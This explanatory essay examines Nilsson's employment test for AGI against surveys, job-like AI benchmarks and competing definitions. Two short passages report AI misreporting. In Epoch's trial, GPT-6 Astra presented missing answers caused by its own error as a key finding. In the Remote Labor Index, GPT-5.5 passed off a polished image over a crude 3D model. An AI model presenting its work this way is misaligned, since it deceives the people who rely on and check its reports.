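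The human standard can also change. Professionals who use AI tools may do better work each year, which would make the test harder for an AI system to pass. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this by fixing the standard at human performance in 2025.

### Training, help, cost and time

A new employee gets training, so it seems fair to give a machine some too. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and educator, includes training in his Turing-AGI Test, which he describes in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026). The candidate gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-call software. A judge designs several days of work for it, which might start with training as a call-centre operator and move on to real calls, with feedback along the way. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

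The judge does not reveal the work in advance because, as Ng points out, AI developers tune their models to published benchmarks, at least indirectly. But one surprise job shows only that the machine can do that job, and Ng does not specify how many judges or jobs would be enough. The test lasts a few days, which is too short to train an accountant or a lawyer, so unless the machine already knows the profession, the test favours work that people pick up quickly.

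If people secretly help during the work, what they do should not count as the machine's work. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay through a computer interface, is the extreme case. To its customers it can look like a program that does almost anything, but people are doing the work, so Morris and colleagues list it in their grid as "General Non-AI". Tools are different, since human workers use them as well. A fair rule would let the machine use whatever a human in the job could use, and require the tester to report any other help.

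Cost matters because employers will not replace a $60,000 bookkeeper with a machine that costs $1 million a year to run. Nilsson did not set a limit. The Forecasting Research Institute allows running costs of up to five times the cost of the equivalent human labour, which would be $300,000 for the bookkeeper if we count only wages. Other surveys require the machine to be cheaper than people. A system that did the books for $200,000 would meet the institute's cost condition and fail the stricter one. The stricter condition is more useful for forecasting unemployment but less useful for judging danger, because a government might pay ten times a general's salary for a machine that planned wars better.

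The last choice is how long the system has to work without supervision. The charter requires "highly autonomous" systems but gives no length of time. The researcher Richard Ngo makes time the main measure in his "t-AGI" scale. As AISafety.info explains it, a 1-second AGI can do most tasks that take a person one second, such as recognising an object in a picture, while a 1-month AGI can do things like develop a new app. Long tasks are harder partly because errors build up. If a system has a 99% chance of getting through each hour without a serious mistake, and nobody corrects its mistakes, its chance of getting through a 40-hour week is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. For a month of 160 hours, it is about 20%. A system that checks its own work will do better, as people do, but a one-hour trial is weak evidence of whether a machine could hold a job.

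These are the choices that the main definitions make:

| Definition | Work covered | Standard | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson (2005) | Jobs on a long list, manual ones included | Acceptable | Ability is enough |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | Highly autonomous |
| Müller and Bostrom's HLMI | Most professions | Typical human | None |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Most non-physical tasks | Median skilled adult | Can learn new tasks |
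| Turing-AGI Test (Ng) | Remote work that a judge chooses | Skilled human | Several days, with training and feedback |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional | On sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |

### When a contract depended on AGI

For several years, a lot of money depended on the definition of AGI. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and in return OpenAI licensed some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the definition in OpenAI's charter was not concrete enough for a contract like this.

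In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that the companies had privately agreed on a more concrete definition, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to a definition much like the charter's, so a system would have to outperform people at most commercially valuable work and also be able to generate that profit. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect a yearly profit until 2029.

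Accountants can measure profit, but it is a poor test of general ability. A company could make $100 billion from a narrow product that hundreds of millions of people want, such as a search engine. It could also build a machine that does every job and make no profit, if rivals sold similar machines at cost. Under the reported wording, the systems needed only the *ability* to generate the profits, which is harder to measure, and the two companies could have argued at length over it.

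Under a different arrangement announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI (Microsoft, 2025). This took the decision away from a company that stood to gain from it, though the announcement gave no criteria for the panel. The companies also made less depend on the panel's decision. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would now last until 2032 and include models built after AGI. But OpenAI would keep sharing its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first.

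The panel's role lasted only six months. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a new agreement under which OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total. Willison read this as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that the clause was gone. The two companies, with billions of dollars at stake, had tried a profit figure and a panel of experts before settling on a fixed date. So when OpenAI's president suggested in September 2026 that the company had built an AGI, this had no effect on the payments.

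### Surveys of AI researchers

In surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers both when machines would outperform people at every task and when labour would be fully automated. There was a gap between the two forecasts in all three surveys, and in 2023 it was 69 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results. The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants, all of whom had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal.

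One question, which 1,714 people answered, was about tasks. It used Müller and Bostrom's term "high-level machine intelligence" but defined it much more strictly, as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other question, which went to 774 people, was about occupations. It defined "full automation of labor" as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions included instructions to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

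Each participant gave three estimates. Half of them received probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the number of years, and the other half received numbers of years and supplied the probabilities. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. These are the years by which the average gave a 50% chance:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
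|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

If an occupation is a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation of labour should then come no later than HLMI, but respondents in all three surveys expected it generations later.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found the gap between tasks and occupations in the raw answers from 2023, so the curve-fitting did not create it. Among people who gave a number of years, the median for a 50% chance was 20 years for tasks and 70 years for occupations. Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

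Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the two questions got different answers, but they offer several possibilities. Only the tasks question asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the occupations answers may allow for wars and other disasters. This can't explain much of the difference, because even within ten years the median chance was 10% for tasks and zero for occupations, and few people think a disaster in the next decade is likely enough to account for that.

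Earlier questions may also have made occupations seem harder to automate. Participants first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to go. Results from the first survey suggest that naming a job makes a large difference. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, found that participants who had studied in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, but to replace AI researchers only in 109 years. For those who had studied in North America, the figures were 74 and 124 years. These answers are inconsistent, because everything an AI researcher does is a task. Participants may have pictured a long list of small, solvable problems when asked about "every task", and a colleague when asked about an "AI researcher".

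In a preprint of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested two more explanations. One is that people might have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The occupations that participants expected to be automated last count against this. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Participants apparently thought their own kind of work would be harder to automate than physical work such as plumbing.

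The other suggestion is that people answered a question about adoption, although they were told not to. This is more believable because a later report for RAND, by Sarma and colleagues, mistakenly describes the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The survey asked only about what would be feasible. If people who study forecasts for a living can misread the question this way, some participants in a long survey probably did too.

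Naming concrete jobs and confusing feasibility with adoption therefore seem the most likely causes, though nobody has tested either by changing one part of the question at a time. Adamczewski treats the two questions as the same question worded differently and combines the answers with equal weight, which gives a 50% chance by 2073. A combined figure is harder to quote selectively. Of the seven articles in Adamczewski's sample that cited either result, six gave only the earlier date, which was for tasks, and none gave only the later one. But if the two groups had different events in mind, the 2073 date is not a forecast of either event.

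Forecasts also depended on whether people answered with years or with probabilities. For the tasks question in 2023, the 50% point was 17 years away when people supplied the years and 34 years away when they supplied the probabilities. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports the same kind of effect in a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent survey, from April and May 2026, settled many of these choices in advance. It did not repeat the comparison between tasks and occupations, so we can't tell from it whether the gap has closed. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI, as the institute defined it, exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave 2047.

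The 2050 date applies only if the panel comes to agree at all, which the median expert thought 80% likely, so the overall chance of agreement by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 50%) rather than 50%. The question is also about when experts will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does. The main text of the institute's post requires a system to beat a professional at the 90th percentile, but a footnote requires it to beat "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

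## What job-like tests of current AI systems show

Nobody has tested an AI system on Nilsson's whole list of jobs. In the closest experiments, AI systems attempt work that people are normally paid to do, and people judge the results by professional standards. The experiments differ mainly in how much of a job the AI system is given, from one assignment with full instructions to a sample of an office's ordinary work.

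### Single assignments from 44 occupations

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on separate pieces of office work. It covers 44 occupations, chosen as the mainly digital ones with the largest total wages in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks. Each based a request on work they had produced in their job, attached any files it needed, and supplied a finished version. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average, and a few take weeks. Graders from the same occupation then compared the human's version with the AI model's, without being told which was which, and spent over an hour on each comparison. The blinding was imperfect because xAI's model, Grok, occasionally referred to itself by name.

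GDPval has no separate human score because it compares each model's work with a professional's. A model exactly as good as the professionals would win as many comparisons as it lost. If graders called 10% of comparisons ties, it would win 45%, so its work would be rated at least as good 55% of the time. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6% on this measure, a little below parity. Appearance contributed to that score, as Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly.

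Much of the work that lost a comparison was still usable. Other experts reviewed the assignments GPT-5 had lost, and about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". In another 23% they preferred GPT-5's version, and most of the rest were usable but weaker than the human's. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%, so roughly four-fifths of its work overall was at least usable. Nilsson asked for acceptable work, so in this respect GDPval is stricter than the employment test.

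In other respects the test is much easier than a job, because each request contains all the background and the tasks leave out work that depends on unwritten know-how, a company's own software or talking to other people. Patwardhan and colleagues also tried shorter requests, on average 42% of the original length, which did not explain where to find the data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on these because it struggled to work out the context, which employees often have to do.

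Opus 4.1's result is more than a year old, and two newer results compare models with each other rather than with people. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, an internal follow-up with longer projects. But progress has been uneven. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, ran its own adaptation of GDPval in September and put GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, that means a grader would prefer the older model's work about 56% of the time. GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have stopped too early.

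### Whole freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on whole freelance projects. The researchers developed it at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. They collected projects from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote work. One client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with a different stone. Another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and a third wanted a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom.

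Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 such projects, with a median length of 11.5 hours and a median price of $200. The AI system receives the client's brief and files. Three trained evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as meeting the brief at least as well. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Freelancers score 100% by definition, since their work sets the standard.

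At launch in October 2025, the best system, an agent called Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects. Evaluators judged 46% of the failed attempts to be poor quality, sometimes "child-like", and 36% to be incomplete, such as a video that broke off early. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, less than eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 passed 15.8%, its Opus 4.8 passed 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 6.3%. Both companies have since released stronger models.

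Part of this rise came from a larger budget and a better scaffold. The budget per project went up from $30 to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second AI agent now criticises each draft until it approves one or the money runs out. The rise therefore overstates how much the models themselves improved. This doesn't matter for the employment test, because an employer would also use the best scaffold available.

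The project also showed that an AI's work can easily mislead graders. For the bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and untextured, which a grader would notice only by opening the 3D file. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as human evaluators did. Results from job-like tests that rely on AI graders therefore deserve some suspicion.

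The AI systems' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly on projects that had taken freelancers longer, whereas on GDPval it fell as tasks got longer. Models still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some coding work that would take a person hours. These results fit poorly with Ngo's t-AGI scale, which measures a task's difficulty by how long a person takes to do it.

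### Why the two scores are so far apart

GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval but completed only 1.7% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Some of the gap comes from the Remote Labor Index's many 3D models, videos and architectural drawings, which are harder for language models to produce than the documents, spreadsheets and slides that make up much of GDPval.

A system's score also depends on whether a test grades whole projects or their parts. Suppose a project has ten parts, and the client will reject the whole project if any part is unusable. A system that gets each part right 83% of the time, independently of the others, will complete 0.83¹⁰ of its projects, or about 16%. On a test that grades the parts separately, the same work would score 83%. Real mistakes are not independent, since a system that misreads the brief will get several parts wrong together, but we should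 still expect a large gap between the two scores.

Tests that use whole projects are closer to Nilsson's criterion, because an employer pays for work that is fit to use. An architect's plan with the staircase in the wrong place is not fit to use, even if the rooms are well designed.

A project is still only part of a job, however. The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that involves direct contact with clients, such as tutoring, and work whose results take months to judge. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both tests and expect systems with higher scores to be more useful in practice. But they think the tasks are so self-contained that even a high score would not imply that AI could take over an entire digital profession.

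The 15.8% figure also doesn't measure the fraction of jobs that machines can do. A system could reach it by completing every project in about a sixth of the trades, or about a sixth of the projects in every trade. Nilsson's measure would be roughly 16% in the first case and zero in the second, because a worker who can do only a sixth of a job can't hold it. The early successes were concentrated in a few areas, including sound editing, logos and report writing, so the actual pattern is probably somewhere between these two cases.

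### An office and a small business

Epoch AI, a research group, ran a test closer to real employment. In October 2026 it reported giving six models 11 tasks of the kind its own staff do, such as designing graphics, drafting short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

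Epoch graded AI models' work against a list of what it would check in an employee's work, and a score of 100% meant it could safely leave the task to the model. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn against treating this as two-thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements. On every task, Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

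One of Astra's mistakes shows why. It ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities, which a colleague who read only the write-up might have believed.

Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task from the test, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first try and the office had partly automated it. Removing such tasks keeps the test focused on what machines can't yet do, but makes it a poor measure of how much of the office's work they could take over. So far the removals explain little of the low scores, since Fable 5.1 would have had only one pass in twelve with the charts left in. But if Epoch keeps removing tasks in this way, the scores could stay low while machines take over most of the work. *How good are Fable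 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a further round with those two models and four others, in which again none met the standard for an employee.

These were single assignments, whereas an employee has to stay useful for months. The evidence on longer work is thinner and comes mostly from demonstrations. In one, an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that the model coordinated more than 1,000 AI agents around the clock for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop. Length alone is no longer a barrier in software, where an agent can run the program to check whether it works. Office work has fewer such checks, since no test program can establish that a research question was worth asking.

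Running a small business would be a harder test, because customers decide whether the business succeeds. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick describes telling Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales representatives about park and water projects before the projects go out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues.

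That is an impressive start, but the target was a year's income. The trial was written up around the model's launch, so it can show only the plan and the first product. Running the business would mean finding subscribers, dealing with complaints and noticing when a city changes how it publishes its agendas. Mollick calls the model "almost" an AGI, by a definition that covers most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. He acknowledges that this definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

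### Physical and mixed work

None of these tests includes manual work, although Nilsson's list of jobs does. Results that seem to cover manual occupations can be misleading, because doing well on a job's written tasks, such as quoting for a new roof, doesn't show that a model could do the physical work. For example, Fortune (2026) describes MIT research that tested AI models only on text-based tasks. The models generally did better on tasks associated with construction and maintenance than on those of skilled legal and IT roles.

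Testing the rest of the work is slow and sometimes dangerous. A home health aide lifts patients, for example, and an unproven robot could injure them. The OECD has explored an easier method, in which computer scientists look at practical tasks from vocational exams and judge whether AI could carry them out. Experts can rate almost any occupation this way, including those in which a real trial would be unsafe, but each expert has to imagine the setting. "Move the patient to a chair" might mean a calm patient in a tidy ward or a frightened one in a cramped flat, and a robot that could manage the first might drop the second. Two experts who agree about what robots can do may therefore give different ratings.

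Simulation avoids the danger and gives a measured result. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-arm robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, up from 27.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, according to the Hindustan Times. The new model did better than most AI systems built specially to control robots. This is a large gain for a general-purpose model, and it weakens the case for treating physical work as a separate problem that language models cannot handle. But controlling a simulated pair of arms is still far from working a dishwasher's shift in a real kitchen, with wet floors and broken plates.

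### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people looking back would date the creation of AGI to "about this time" and that "it might be about this model", Live Science reported. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, then posted that "AGI has arrived".

Brockman shared Huang's post and added that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. This is hard to test because it doesn't specify which system to examine. Huang also had an obvious commercial interest. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* points out that his post called for 400,000 more of Nvidia's chips, and that he had recently dismissed the term AGI as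 effectively meaningless. The claim that AGI has arrived could still be true, so it has to be judged on the evidence.

OpenAI's evidence consisted mainly of benchmark scores, along with demonstrations and praise from companies that had tried the model. A manager at Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, said that Astra approached legal work "the way a discerning lawyer does". These are some of the scores OpenAI reported:

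| Benchmark | Kind of work | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional assignments with several steps | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 41.4% |

The benchmarks use different scales, so 59.3% on one is not necessarily better than 41.4% on another. Still, Astra's scores were close to perfect in mathematics but far from perfect on the benchmarks that most resemble a job.

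A week after the launch, the AGI Society examined the claims in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, test or threshold, so the society compared what was publicly known about Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the years, including Turing's game, the coffee test and Nilsson's employment test. No one had evaluated Astra directly on several of the abilities involved, and for Turing's game the society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models.

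The society also distinguished what Astra could do from what OpenAI could do. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model produced the proposed proof and that Astra formalised and verified it. If "AGI" describes a single system, Astra gets no credit for coming up with the proof. Nilsson's measure of progress is broader because it counts the jobs that machines can do collectively.

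Other researchers objected to inferring AGI from benchmark results. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. The group that runs the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, which Astra had just mastered, said it was not claiming the model was an AGI. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, had proposed ten varied tasks with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and considered eight successes strong evidence of generality. Marcus credited Astra with one or two.

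To apply Nilsson's test, OpenAI would have to name the exact system, including its scaffold and any robot it controls. Testers would then draw jobs from a long list, including manual ones, and give the system the training a newcomer gets. Employers would judge whether it did each job acceptably for long enough to matter. The launch provided no evidence close to this. For example, praise from a legal software company is some evidence of how well the system drafts documents, but it doesn't show whether the system can deal with an anxious client.

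The limited evidence counts against a pass. Astra fell short of an employee's standard in Epoch's office and scored 29.8% with RoboDojo's simulated arms. These results are enough to fail a test that requires every job. They are less decisive for a definition that requires only most office work, because 11 tasks from one research group are a small and probably hard sample. A defender of Brockman could reasonably choose such a definition, but would have to state that choice and provide trials to support the claim.

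### What employment figures can add

If a machine holds a job for a year and nobody has to repair its work, it can evidently do that job. But employment statistics showing that people still hold a job don't establish that machines can't do it, since employers may keep people on for reasons unrelated to what machines can do.

Cost is one of these reasons, and checking is a large part of it. In GDPval's graded sample, a professional needed 404 minutes for an average assignment, and GPT-5 was about 90 times faster. But a person took 109 minutes to review the machine's version, and would have to redo the work in the 61% of cases where it was not good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues' method gives a total of about 4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 minutes, or roughly 360, which is only 11% less than the professional would need alone. If 90% of the machine's versions were good enough, the total would fall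 to about 154 minutes. The 90-fold saving would come only when the employer no longer had to check. Jobs might therefore change slowly even while machines improve a great deal, and then change quickly once employers trust them.

People can also trust AI with work it can't do reliably. According to Fortune, the consulting firm Deloitte produced reports in 2025 for government clients in Australia and Canada that turned out to be full of fabrications. Law and habit slow the adoption of new technology as well, and factories took decades to reorganise around electricity.

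The freelance market has fewer of these obstacles, since a client can choose not to post the next project. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork through about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that after ChatGPT appeared, demand fell by about 7% for the kinds of work most exposed to language models. Freelancers' education, experience and ratings also became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while their hourly rate became more useful. Clients apparently saw less reason to pay extra for a better-qualified freelancer.

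That is good evidence that AI has changed what clients want, but it can't be used to count the jobs that machines can do. A shop owner who drafts product descriptions with a chatbot and then edits them no longer hires a copywriter, even though the chatbot did only part of the copywriter's work. New work can also hide the loss of old work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours.

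Surveys of workplaces have the same limitation. Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos asked workers whether AI now handled all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. One in five said yes for at least one of ten tasks. The most common was analysing data, at 7.1%. A colleague who loses one task usually keeps the job. Layoffs are closer to a measure of whole jobs, and Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count of more than 100,000 American job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. But companies choose which reason to give, and adopting AI sounds better to investors than falling sales. Some may also have cut staff in the hope that AI could do the work, which doesn't prove that it can.

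Employment figures are more useful as a check on the tests. The Upwork study covers over two million contracts, compared with 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index, and developers can't tune a model to it. Suppose the automation rate on the Index rose to 90%, at a price well below a freelancer's, while clients kept hiring people for the same work. Habit could explain a delay, but after a few years it would be more likely that clients needed something the test had left out.

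## How the employment test compares with other definitions of AGI

Nilsson's test measures only whether a machine can do the work. Other researchers define AGI by the mental abilities a system has, by how efficiently it learns, or by whether it could survive without people. A machine could meet any of these definitions and fail the employment test, or pass the test without meeting the definition.

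### Scoring human mental abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and proposes measuring them with the kind of psychological tests used on people. These tests might explain mistakes that an employer notices but doesn't understand, for example by showing that an assistant reasons well but remembers nothing from the day before.

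Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from about a century of test results. If people who do well on one kind of puzzle also tend to do well on another, psychologists infer that both draw on the same underlying ability. The list has ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10% of the score, and a total of 100% counts as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues specify the tasks but provide no automatic test, so people have to give the tasks to a system and grade the results themselves.

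| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a probability problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several constraints | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
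| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a draft novel seen yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

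GPT-4 was released in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025. As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page listed no scores for newer models, so the table is a poor guide to what AI can do now.

On the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, which scores ten abilities separately, GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, a weakness they call "amnesia". Developers work around it by giving a model very long documents to reread, or a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", and argue that they hide the weakness and fail on work that builds up over weeks. The total score can also hide the weakness, because a system with no long-term memory could still score 90%, so they recommend publishing all ten scores.

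The best argument for this approach is that it tests the abilities that jobs have in common. A tester who finds that a system can't store memories can predict problems in hundreds of occupations without trying any of them. The employment test would reveal the same problems one job at a time, and short trials might miss them.

The two tests disagree when a system successfully works around a missing ability. Suppose a bookkeeping system forgets every conversation but keeps a file on each client and consults it before replying. If the books are right and the clients are content, an employer has no reason to complain, and the file is a tool like any accountant's ledger. A tester who followed Hendrycks and colleagues strictly would still mark the system down for forgetting. The employer's verdict is the better way to judge whether a machine could replace the bookkeeper.

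A system could also score 100% and fail the employment test. A well-educated adult can't fit a roof or audit a company without training, so a system with a perfect score could be unable to do either. Nilsson's test allows for training, and a system with a good memory could presumably learn to audit. It still couldn't fit a roof, because the score leaves out physical skills.

A full score is also more than most jobs require. A deaf accountant could lose up to 10 points for auditory processing and still be excellent at the job. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are only one reasonable choice, and that a person scoring 100% would have mastered everything on the list, unlike an ordinary graduate.

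They distinguish AGI from economically valuable AI because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can generate billions of dollars without being intelligent. They use the term "Replacement AI" for an AI that performs almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, so that human labour becomes economically obsolete. This is their closest category to a machine that passes the employment test, but it is stricter, because a machine that did every job adequately at twice the price of human labour would pass Nilsson's test without being Replacement AI.

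Under these definitions, the worry that machines could replace human workers is mostly about Replacement AI, and AGI could arrive well before it. This is partly a dispute over labels, but separate labels make it easier to see that forecasting an office full of capable software is different from forecasting an economy without human workers.

### Learning new skills efficiently

Reasoning about unfamiliar problems contributes only a tenth of the score that Hendrycks and colleagues use, whereas the AI researcher François Chollet equates intelligence with dealing with the unfamiliar. In a 2019 paper, he proposed measuring a system's general intelligence by how efficiently it acquires new skills rather than by the skills it already has. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper for a benchmark Chollet designed, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human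 can.

Chollet's reason is that developers can increase a program's skill at a task by training it on more data. A program that has played millions of games of Go may beat every human champion, but a child who learns the rules in the morning and plays sensibly by the afternoon has learned from far less practice. A test of the skills a program already has therefore partly measures how much effort the developers put into training.

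The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is designed to measure learning directly. In each game, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment to work out how the objects behave, guess what counts as winning and plan how to do it. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and require only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and that some things fall.

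Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of the ten completed every level. The claim that humans can solve all the games is therefore about people collectively, and a typical person might not finish them all. Nilsson's claim that humans already do all the jobs on his list is also about people collectively.

If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and an AI system takes *a*, the system scores (*h*/*a*)², with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. With a baseline of 10 moves, a system that takes 20 scores (10/20)² = 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Squaring the ratio heavily penalises trial and error. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that only moves in the game count, so a system can reason for as long as it likes between them without lowering its score.

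At the launch in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Scores then rose quickly, but they depended heavily on the test set-up. The July results below come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and most of the later ones come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Month (2026) | Standard set-up | Developer's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
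| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Fable 5.2 leads in the standard column, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads in the column for OpenAI's settings. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's settings also carry forward the model's reasoning from each move and summarise it when it gets too long. The effect is largest when the model does little reasoning per move. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, at its "low" setting for reasoning effort, scored 17.5% without these features and 98.0% with them. Astra's score in the standard set-up therefore depended heavily on how well it could take notes.

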